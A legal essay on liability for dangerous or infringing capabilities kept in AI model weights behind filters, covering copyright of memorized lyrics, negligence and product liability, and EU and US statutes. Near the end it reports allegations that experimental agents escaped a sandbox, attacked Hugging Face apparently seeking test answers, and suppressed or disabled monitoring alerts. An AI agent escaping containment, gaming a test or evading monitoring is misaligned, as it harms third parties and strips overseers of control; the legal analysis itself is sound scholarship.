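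Lemley and Cooper reply that the comparison with brain scans is mistaken about causation. In those experiments another system produces the picture, whereas a language model produces the text itself. Careful studies also check that the prompt couldn't have supplied the answer. This is a good reply for long passages, because a one-sentence prompt can't supply the hundreds of pages of a novel that a model produces in response.

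The encrypted file is a better example, but it doesn't help a developer that relies on a filter, because the developer has the key. It can run the model without the filter, and its engineers probably do so routinely when they test it. The example would fit a song that nobody, including the developer, had any practical way to extract.

At the other extreme, Utsunomiya and colleagues hold that copyright infringement is complete at the moment of copying. They compare a developer that adds a filter later to a thief who returns stolen goods, which may reduce the sentence but doesn't undo the theft. In their view, the developer would still be liable for what it did in training even if a perfect remedy made the model's answers statistically identical to those of a model never trained on the song.

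They also argue that weights are a copy of a work if anyone can reconstruct it by any technical means, however difficult, and that what a customer sees in a chat window is irrelevant. This is their main disagreement with Lemley and Cooper.

The argument about the past is sound if the training was unlawful, but that is an assumption, and the American judges who have ruled on language models have mostly disagreed with it. The argument also treats filters and unlearning as equally useless, although they differ a great deal in their effect on future copying. Companies copy their models onto new servers all the time. If the weights contain the song, each transfer makes another unlawful copy of it. Successful unlearning would prevent those further copies, which a filter can't do.

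The table applies these views to a model that readily recites a song when its filter is off.

| View | Do the weights contain a copy? | What the filter changes |
|---|---|---|
| LG München I | Yes | Stops further copies in answers, but leaves the one in the weights |
| Lemley and Cooper | Yes, because extraction is easy | Might make the copy too trivial to infringe, and supports fair use |
| Utsunomiya and colleagues | Yes | Nothing, except perhaps the size of the damages |
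| Haviv and colleagues | Extraction alone doesn't prove it | A great deal, because the risk lies in the outputs |
| US Copyright Office | Yes, if they hold protected material | Supports fair use |

*Getty* doesn't fit neatly into the table, because Justice Smith found that the model in front of her stored none of the photographs.

### Fair use and the invisible copy

Filters help developers most when they claim fair use under American law. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Several of these factors favor the developer more when the copy never reaches the public.

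In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed that the company's models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that using the books to train the models was fair use. The authors hadn't alleged that users received infringing text, and Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. Alsup remarked that the case would have been different if users had received such text. A filter can therefore help a developer's fair use defense even when the court assumes that the books are in the weights.

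The filter did not help Anthropic defend its separate library of pirated books, which Alsup refused to excuse. That part of *Bartz* supports Utsunomiya and colleagues, since no later precaution could change how the company had acquired the files. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey*. Meta had trained its Llama models to avoid reciting their training data, and even prompts designed to defeat this produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. Meta won mainly because the authors failed to show that Llama had harmed the market for their work, and Chhabria stressed how thin their evidence was. If Llama can recite an author's whole novel, that author would have a much stronger case.

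The Copyright Office's report also advises that the amount copied should weigh less heavily against training when guardrails effectively limit the model's ability to output protected material. But it recognizes a harm that no lyrics filter can prevent, which it calls market dilution. If a model floods the market with new songs, human songwriters may earn less even though none of those songs copies theirs. Lemley and Cooper say this theory contradicts existing case law.

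*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* shows that a developer can lose a fair use defense even when its tool's outputs don't reproduce the copied material. Ross trained a legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters' headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The tool didn't show users the headnotes, and in February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas counted that in Ross's favor when he considered the amount taken. But he rejected the fair use defense, primarily because Ross was building a competitor to Thomson Reuters' own service. His decision didn't concern generative AI. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, heard Ross's appeal in December 2025. In their 2026 article, Lemley and Cooper wrote that only district courts had so far ruled on whether training is fair use.

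The important question for the songwriter would be whether the model replaces a licensed source of her lyrics. Websites pay to display lyrics, so a chatbot that recites them on request competes with an existing market. An effective filter removes most of that competition. Lemley and Cooper think a dormant copy that only helps the model write new text could be fair use for much the same reasons as the training itself. They note, however, that companies sell access to the model but usually not to the training data.

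Germany has no general fair use defense, only a list of specific exceptions. The Munich judges decided that none of them covered the copy of the songs in the model, so OpenAI's filters, however good, could not make that copy lawful.

### Who makes the output

When a song does get past the filter, the answer on the user's screen is a further copy, which raises the question of who made it. American courts generally hold a person directly liable for a copy only if it results from that person's own volitional conduct. In the 2008 *Cablevision* case, a cable company let subscribers record programs on its computers. The Second Circuit held that the subscriber made each recording, because the subscriber pressed the button and the system automatically carried out the command.

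Haviv and colleagues rely on this reasoning to stress the user's part in extracting text from a model. If the user makes the copy, the developer can be liable only for helping, and *Cox* has made that very hard to prove. But a chatbot does more than a video recorder. A *Cablevision* subscriber chose a program that a television channel was transmitting, whereas a user who types a song's title supplies none of its words, which come from weights that the developer trained.

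LG München I held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics because the company controlled the process that produced them, and a simple question from a user didn't take that control away. The judges accepted that a user who provokes an output can become responsible for it instead. The claim against OpenAI didn't depend on knowledge, so the company's argument that an operator doesn't know in advance what its model will generate was no defense, even if it is true.

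GEMA had also argued that OpenAI influenced the answers by choosing the training texts and deciding whether to install filters. A good filter might still help a developer under the Munich rule, because if only people using an elaborate jailbreak can get the song, they look much like users who provoke an output. But if the filter misses an ordinary request, the developer remains responsible even if the failure was unexpected.

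Lemley and Cooper mention that a court might similarly find no volitional act behind the copy in the weights, because nobody decided that the model should retain that particular song. But the developer did decide to train on the song, and Harrison was held liable for copying "He's So Fine" even though he didn't decide to copy it.

### Control and profit

A developer can also be liable for its users' infringement without knowing about it. Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement. *Cox* did not change this rule.

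The leading internet case is *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001). Napster ran a central index that people used to find one another's music files, and it reserved the right to expel users. The Ninth Circuit held that a company with such a right must exercise it "to its fullest extent" to avoid vicarious liability. Napster then built a filter, which it said was more than 99% effective. The trial judge ordered the service to stay offline until the filter worked better, and in 2002 the Ninth Circuit upheld that order.

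A songwriter could present an output filter as proof of control, arguing that a company able to recognize and block lyrics can supervise what its users receive and has failed to stop any song that gets through. This is a disadvantage of having a filter, but probably a small one. The developer of a hosted model runs every request on its own computers and can close any account, so it would struggle to deny having control even without a filter. Leaving the filter out would only give the songwriter a better argument that the developer hadn't used that control.

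The filter helps the developer on the question of profit. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the vicarious liability part of the verdict against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. Many chatbot subscriptions also charge a flat monthly fee. The songwriter would have to show that access to lyrics attracts customers, and a company that blocks lyrics turns those customers away.

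The developer of an open-weight model has much less control over its users, and so less to fear from this rule. But it has a bigger problem if the weights contain the song because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy of the song, while a company with a hosted model keeps its copies to itself. They see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but they think a strict application of the law does so.

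### What willfulness costs

Knowledge matters again when a court calculates damages. An American copyright owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages instead of proving a loss. These usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to believe it was infringing.

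The jury in *Cox* found the infringement willful, which raised the maximum statutory damages for the 10,017 works to about $1.5 billion. It awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work. For the 500 songs in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the ordinary range would be $375,000 to $15 million, and a finding of willfulness would raise the maximum to $75 million.

"Willful" here usually means that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. The Second Circuit also accepts willful blindness to the copyright owner's rights. A developer that forbade its staff to study memorization would still be liable for the copy, and the ban could help the songwriter prove willfulness and win higher damages.

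A lyrics filter can be evidence for either side. The songwriter will argue that a developer builds one only if it suspects that the model has memorized lyrics. The developer will answer that it built the filter to respect her rights, and that it had good reason to believe the copy in the weights was lawful. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* make that belief reasonable in the United States, at least for material it acquired legally, so a developer could know that the model contains the song without knowing that the copy is unlawful.

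Statutory damages are awarded per work, however many times the defendant copied it. If the song in the weights is an infringing copy, the songwriter is entitled to one award whether the filter let through a million recitals or none. The number of recitals would still influence the amount a jury chose within the statutory range.

### Destroying the model

American judges can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the molds, master tapes and other articles "by means of which such copies" may be reproduced. A model that has produced infringing lyrics might count as such an article even if the court didn't consider the weights a copy. In its original complaint, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its work.

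Destroying the weights would be a drastic response to one memorized song, since the model also uses them to answer questions about French and arithmetic. Lemley and Cooper say there are good equitable reasons against it. They also warn that an order to remove the song, though it seems milder, may be impossible to carry out. A judge could instead order the developer to maintain a filter, and a developer with a good filter can argue that this protects the songwriter well enough. Anthropic and the music publishers agreed to much the same arrangement while their lawsuit continued.

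Utsunomiya and colleagues would say that this encourages companies to copy first and filter later. If a company will at worst be ordered to delete the source files or block some answers, it may find infringing cheaper than buying a license, and it keeps the head start it got from the material. They want remedies that apply to the model itself. To make these less ruinous, they propose that developers save frequent snapshots of a model during training. A company that had used a song unlawfully could then go back to the last snapshot from before the model was trained on it and retrain from there.

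This would work better for a text that first appeared late in training than for a popular song, which might appear in the first hour and many times afterwards. For the song, the developer would have to start almost from scratch.

The Munich judgment already puts OpenAI under some of this pressure, although it orders no destruction. OpenAI told the judges that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany, which it argued would be disproportionate to nine songs. It also argued that GEMA should have to deposit security in line with OpenAI's German revenue before enforcing the ban. The judges set the security at €200,000.

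## Reasonable care: choosing between a filter and removal

Suppose someone gets past a hosted model's filter, makes a biological weapon with the model's help and uses it. The victims would struggle to show that the developer aided and abetted the attack, because the developer was trying to block such help. They would have a better chance suing for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger.

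In a negligence claim, once a developer's tests show that its model could help build a weapon, the danger is foreseeable, and the dispute is about whether the filter was an adequate response. If it was, the developer can win despite having known about the capability. A developer that skipped the tests and knew nothing can still lose if a reasonable company would have run them, whatever its motive for skipping them. Proving willful blindness therefore adds little, although jurors who saw a deliberate attempt to avoid the truth might award punitive damages.

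### Duty and causation when the user is a criminal

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. To prove negligence, the victims must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. People generally owe this duty to anyone their activities might foreseeably injure, but judges sometimes rule that there is no duty, especially when someone else's crime caused the harm. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers don't have to find out whether their customers have driver's licenses.

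The lawsuits over fertilizer bombs may be the closest precedents. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, the building's owner sued several fertilizer manufacturers, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products much harder to turn into bombs. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing had lost a similar case the year before. In both cases, the manufacturers had left a dangerous capability in a useful product without anything like an output filter.

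An AI developer can't rely on these decisions with much confidence, because the courts thought the manufacturers couldn't have foreseen the bombings. Anthropic would have trouble claiming it couldn't have foreseen misuse of Fable 5 after publishing its own finding on the model's biological capability. A model can also supply the expertise an attacker lacks, whereas the bombers had to know how to turn fertilizer into an explosive.

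Some people in the industry would like judges to rule that developers of general-purpose models never owe such a duty. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications, not the underlying models, should give rise to liability. Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption indefensible but accepts that judges may need to limit the duty in many situations.

A warning about a particular user makes a duty easier to establish. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes a complaint by a woman suing OpenAI for negligence and defective design. She says she told OpenAI that a user, whom she named, was generating defamatory, clinical-sounding reports about her with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI chose not to intervene. She says he was sending the reports to her family and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards that made the model reject false premises and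 refuse harmful content.

The victims must also prove causation, which means showing that the attack wouldn't have happened, or would have done less damage, if the developer had taken proper care. Their claim fails if the attacker could have got the same help from a textbook or another company's model. A claim that the developer should have removed the capability may also fail if the attacker uploaded scientific papers from which even a model without that knowledge could have worked out the answer.

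A deliberate crime can also break the legal chain of causation between a careless act and an injury. But the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes an exception when the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who negligently fits a useless lock can't escape liability because a burglar committed the theft. A biology filter exists to stop people who want to make weapons, so a court that found the filter inadequate would have good reason to apply the same exception.

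### A cost comparison with invented figures

The remaining element is breach, meaning that the developer took too little care. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

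B < P × L

The table applies this test to the biology example, using invented figures in millions of dollars. The expected harm of $100 million could represent a 1% chance, over the model's lifetime, of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Removing the capability costs $40 million because the model becomes less useful for vaccine research and other legitimate biology.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
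|---|---|---|
| Expected harm with no precaution | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm with a filter | 10 | 100 |
| Expected harm after removal | 2 | 2 |
| Harm that removal prevents beyond what a filter prevents | 8 | 98 |
| Cost of removal | 40 | 40 |
| Does reasonable care require removal? | No | Yes |

For the hosted model, a filter prevents $90 million of expected harm, so the developer must install one if it costs less than $90 million. Removing the capability as well would cost $40 million and prevent only another $8 million of expected harm. A developer that keeps the capability and installs the filter has therefore taken reasonable care, even though it knows that some danger remains.

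If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. Removal then prevents $98 million of expected harm for the same $40 million, so a developer that relied on its filter would be negligent.

An open-weight developer could instead keep the weights private and host the model. Society would then lose the benefits of publishing them, which lets independent researchers study how the model works and makes the market less dependent on a few companies. Suppose those benefits are worth $30 million. Hosting the model with a filter then costs society $40 million, which is the lost benefits plus $10 million in expected harm. Publishing it after removal costs $42 million. The totals are so close that a court should probably accept either choice.

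The victims may do better to argue that the developer should have built a better filter than to argue for removal. If spending another $3 million on the filter would have reduced the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million, the developer was negligent not to spend it. Proposing a better filter also lets the victims avoid a long argument about how much useful biology a model would lose through removal.

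### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody can estimate these numbers with much precision. In the example, the filter reduces the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1%. If it actually reduced the chance only to 0.5%, the expected harm would be $50 million, and removal would be worth its cost because it would prevent $48 million of that. A year without an attack would be very weak evidence about which figure is right, since an attack would be unlikely in either case.

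The conclusion for the hosted model holds even with fairly large errors in the estimates. Removal becomes worthwhile only if the filter leaves more than $42 million of expected harm, over four times the estimate. But a developer has an interest in underestimating the harm and overestimating the cost of removal, and it usually has most of the evidence on both.

The example also ignores theft, although Ramakrishnan argues that courts must consider stolen weights as seriously as intentional releases. Thieves are probably more dangerous than ordinary customers, so suppose the expected harm from a stolen model is $1 billion. A 5% chance of theft would raise the total expected harm of relying on the filter from $10 million to about $60 million:

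0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5

Removal might then be worth $40 million even for a hosted model, as long as the thief couldn't easily restore the capability. Better security might achieve the same reduction for less.

Removal may also work less well than the table assumes, since fine-tuning can sometimes restore the removed capabilities. For the open-weight model, removal is worth its cost only if it leaves less than $60 million of expected harm. Otherwise, the careful choice may be to withhold the weights.

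Expected values also do not distinguish many small losses from one enormous one. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $100 million, but a community could recover much more easily from losing $100 million. Society may reasonably pay more than $100 million to avoid the gamble, and thousands of deaths are hard to value in dollars.

Jurors will also see only the case in which the filter failed, so a precaution that worked 999 times in 1,000 can look foolish to them. The developer's best protection is a record, made before launch, of the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. But that record could ruin its defense if it shows that the developer never considered removal or ignored its own estimates.

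### Whether a filtered model is a defective product

The victims could also claim that the model was a defective product. American law holds sellers responsible for defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. But as Ramakrishnan notes, no state court has clearly decided whether software counts as a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026.

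A model's dangerous capability would be a design defect, because every copy has it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* says that a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. This is close to the test for negligence. The victims would usually need an expert to show that the developer could have trained a safer model without losing too much of the original's usefulness.

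On the invented figures, a hosted model trained without the dangerous material isn't a reasonable alternative, because it loses too much. The developer can also argue that customers receive the whole system, including the filter, and that the filter is already the safer design. A notice in the terms of service forbidding users to make weapons would be a much weaker answer, because under the Restatement a manufacturer can't rely on a warning if it could reasonably have designed the danger out.

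California lets plaintiffs use a second test, which asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works better for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself than for one that answers a question about viruses, since most people have no particular expectations about how a chatbot should handle such a question. California also makes the comparison of risks and benefits easier for plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused their injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. An AI developer would therefore have to produce its own evidence of the drawbacks of removal.

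Open-weight developers might compare themselves to a manufacturer whose customer removed a safety guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the danger of such a modification even when it isn't liable for the design. A warning could have helped the grocery worker, but it wouldn't stop someone who removes a model's safeguards to make a weapon. The duty to warn therefore does very little for the victims of an attack, who would have to argue that the developer shouldn't have published that model's weights.

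Product liability is also mostly limited to commercial sales and distribution, so it may not cover stolen weights, models that a company uses only internally, or many free open-weight releases. The general duty of reasonable care can cover all of these, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence law.

### Negligence or strict liability

Some risk remains even when a developer is careful. In the example, the filtered hosted model still causes $10 million of expected harm, and under negligence the victims bear it. Supporters of strict liability think the developer should pay because it chose to offer the model, profits from it and understands the risks better than anyone else. Under strict liability, victims also wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its engineers don't fully understand.

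In the English case *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam-powered traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge reasoned that if the profits from a dangerous machine can't cover the damage it does, its use harms the public and ought to stop.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose removing the biology capability would cost society $40 million but reduce the developer's own income by only $5 million, because most of the benefit goes to patients and other researchers. Under strict liability, the developer would remove the capability, since it would save $8 million in expected damages and lose $5 million in income. Society would give up $40 million to prevent $8 million of harm. Under negligence, the developer could keep the capability behind the filter without paying for the remaining harm.

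Economists who favor strict liability answer that the government should subsidize activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't affect this choice. A developer that received $35 million regardless of what its model could do would still gain by removing the capability. The government would have to pay specifically for keeping it, and do the same for countless other abilities.

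A general rule of strict liability for misuse would also cover ordinary products. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for the theft just because the model taught well.

Some scholars, including Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, propose a narrower version, which would extend the existing strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to some kinds of AI. Courts have generally applied that rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also excludes activities in common usage, and Ramakrishnan expects powerful models to become common. He adds that it is hard to distinguish, say, a model that can attack a power grid on its own from one that can find flaws in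 complicated software.

That last objection is weaker in biology. Ramakrishnan himself says the ability to design new pathogens without human help could plausibly count as an abnormally dangerous capability. A legislature could name a few such capabilities and leave everything else to negligence law. Whether a developer could pay for the damage is a harder question.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. Without precautions, the chance of the catastrophe is 2%. The developer can choose among three safety programs. Since it can't lose more than it owns, its own expected loss is much smaller than society's. The table gives the results under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

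| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 205 |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive program, but a strictly liable developer that cares only about money chooses the basic one. A negligence rule can produce a better result than strict liability. If courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer can avoid all liability by spending $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic program.

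The figures don't support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. If only that program counts as reasonable care, the developer must spend $200 million to escape liability, and it will still prefer the basic program at $60 million unless its managers fear bankruptcy for other reasons. So for the largest catastrophes, neither rule gives a developer enough reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion through other arguments and wants regulators to oversee developers before any harm occurs.

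### Keeping a capability behind controls

The harm done by removing a capability depends on who needs it, and in cybersecurity the people who need it include those trying to prevent attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at hacking. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to selected organizations, including some that look after critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

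Removing the capability would have prevented all of this. An attacker and a defender both have to find the flaw, and they differ in what they do next. A developer that made its model bad at finding flaws would protect the public from that model, but the flaws would remain for someone else's model to find.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its rerouting safeguards in place. The announcement acknowledged that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. In a negligence claim, that acknowledgment is strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. It is also evidence that Anthropic considered the danger and acted on it before the release.

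OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for cybersecurity in February 2026. Individual users can verify their identity, businesses can request access for whole teams, and some security researchers can apply to an invitation-only program. Such arrangements reduce the burden of filtering, because the people who most need the capability keep it. But a developer can also be negligent in deciding who gets access. If it gives a dangerous model to someone it barely checked, it can't defend itself by describing how well the public version's filter works.

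The benefit to defenders may also be temporary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April that other companies would soon have equally capable models and that Chinese open-weight models would match them within a year and a half. If he is right, controlled access gives defenders time to repair their systems, and a developer that removed the capability would have wasted some of that time. Ramakrishnan suggests that once everybody has such models, it may often be better to publish one because it could help defenders more than attackers, though he says the balance between attack and defense remains an open question.

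The argument for gated access is less convincing in biology. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send customers the repair, but a new vaccine takes far longer to test, manufacture and distribute. Giving researchers early access to a model with pathogen-related capabilities is still valuable, but it doesn't protect people as quickly if an attacker gets similar access.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument for controls outside the model in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to willing customers or to fraud victims, and the text may be identical in both cases. A model that refused every such request would be useless for marketing, but an email provider can see when a message is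 going to a million strangers and contains a suspicious link. They conclude that many defenses belong in the surrounding systems.

Some capabilities, such as writing sales emails, are harmful only in certain circumstances, which is a reason not to remove them. It is also a reason to judge a hosted model together with its filter, monitoring and customer checks. This reasoning gives little support to a developer that publishes its model's weights and so gives up those controls. It is also weaker for requests that depend less on context. For example, very few people have a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot for complete instructions for making a pathogen more contagious.

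### California's case against OpenAI

A filter on a public product doesn't protect anyone from the unfiltered model inside the company. That problem is central to a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026.

The lawsuit concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models running as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment but reached the internet. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and says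 they accessed five customer datasets.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, and had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint says OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with them. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

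A developer has to test its model with the safeguards off to find out what the model can do, so running the unfiltered model is not careless in itself. The allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards is therefore weaker than the allegation that it ran the model in a flawed environment and didn't watch it closely enough. A developer that turns off one precaution for a good reason needs others that still work without it, such as a reliable barrier between the model and the internet.

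California also alleges that the July attack was one of many failures. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Any escapes OpenAI knew about before the July attack would be better evidence that it could foresee the attack than general warnings about AI and hacking. The total doesn't show how many it knew about by then, because some may have happened or been discovered later.

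According to another allegation, which Boone (2026) recounts in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The cost comparison treats a filter's failure rate as a property of the filter alone. But if a model that is good at hacking can also interfere with the software that monitors it, retaining that capability makes the safeguard less reliable and strengthens the case for removal.

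California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (an interference with rights that the whole community shares). It wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the return of any profits from the alleged violations. Because California hasn't sued for negligence, a judge could rule in its favor without deciding whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care.

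Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, would test the law of negligence more directly. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state filed the suit on June 1, with claims for both negligence and strict liability. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges in its complaint that the defendants pursued profit "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users and the public, and much less about what happens during testing.

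In OpenAI's public reply to California, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The reply doesn't address the allegations one by one. Xinhua adds that the new measures include more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. These measures show that more precautions were possible, but not that OpenAI should have recognized the need for them before July. It appears that OpenAI has not yet formally answered the complaint in court and that no court has ruled on it.

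The spokesperson also said that California was singling out OpenAI over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". In a negligence case, that would be a partial defense at best. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. OpenAI would have a better argument if it could show that no lab knew how to contain such agents reliably, but a court might then question its decision to run hundreds of them.

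## Statutory duties: where the law asks for safeguards or for removal

In a negligence suit, a court judges the developer's filter only after somebody has been hurt. Legislators can set the standard beforehand, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models. None of these laws requires a developer to remove a dangerous capability from the weights if other safeguards control the risk. A few narrower rules apply to the model itself, mainly when nobody could lawfully use the capability or when the developer had no right to the training data.

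### Copyright in the European code

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may prove compliance in other ways, and that the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models start on August 2, 2026. Most of the leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

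The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. An output filter is the obvious safeguard. The commitment also applies when a developer supplies its model to another company under contract, so a filter that runs only on the developer's own chatbot may not be enough.

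Earlier drafts came closer to regulating the weights. The second draft prescribed measures against overfitting, where a model matches its training examples too closely, which can lead it to repeat them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Another law firm, Slaughter and May, quotes the third draft as requiring "reasonable efforts" to limit memorization, but only where it made a model repeatedly produce infringing outputs. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version contains no measure on memorization in the model.

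A developer can therefore satisfy this part of the Code and still lose in a court that follows the Munich ruling on copies in the weights. The copyright chapter itself states that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

Signatories must also give copyright owners a way to submit detailed complaints electronically, and deal with those complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. A songwriter who has got the model to output her lyrics can use this procedure to put the developer on notice.

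### Testing without the safeguards

The AI Act is stricter about models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the Act presumes a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and reduce the risks found. These duties apply whether or not the developer has signed the Code.

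The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way of fulfilling these duties. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. The list therefore covers biological weapons but not song lyrics.

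The chapter's examples of acceptable safeguards, in no order of preference, include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and must suit the way the developer releases the model. A good filter could meet that standard for a hosted model but is very unlikely to meet it for an open-weight model with a serious biological capability.

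The chapter is much more demanding about finding out what the filter conceals. In outline, a developer has to:

1. Measure the model's full capabilities, using methods at least as good as those of the likely attackers. The testers need suitable access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards.
2. Test how well the safeguards work, including when someone tries to defeat them.
3. Report to the EU's AI Office how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the "fully elicited" model, meaning the model when testers have drawn out everything they can.
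4. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error in case someone gets around the safeguards.

The comparison in the report comes close to measuring the retained capability directly. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer must improve the safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market. Removing the capability might be the best solution, but the developer may choose another that works.

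Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators before launch. After launch, they must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. A developer that followed these rules couldn't withhold the relevant facts from its evaluators, as Pentalpha did when it didn't tell its lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer.

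### California and New York

According to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), California's law on frontier models took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure, so it excludes models trained with less computing power, however capable they are. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

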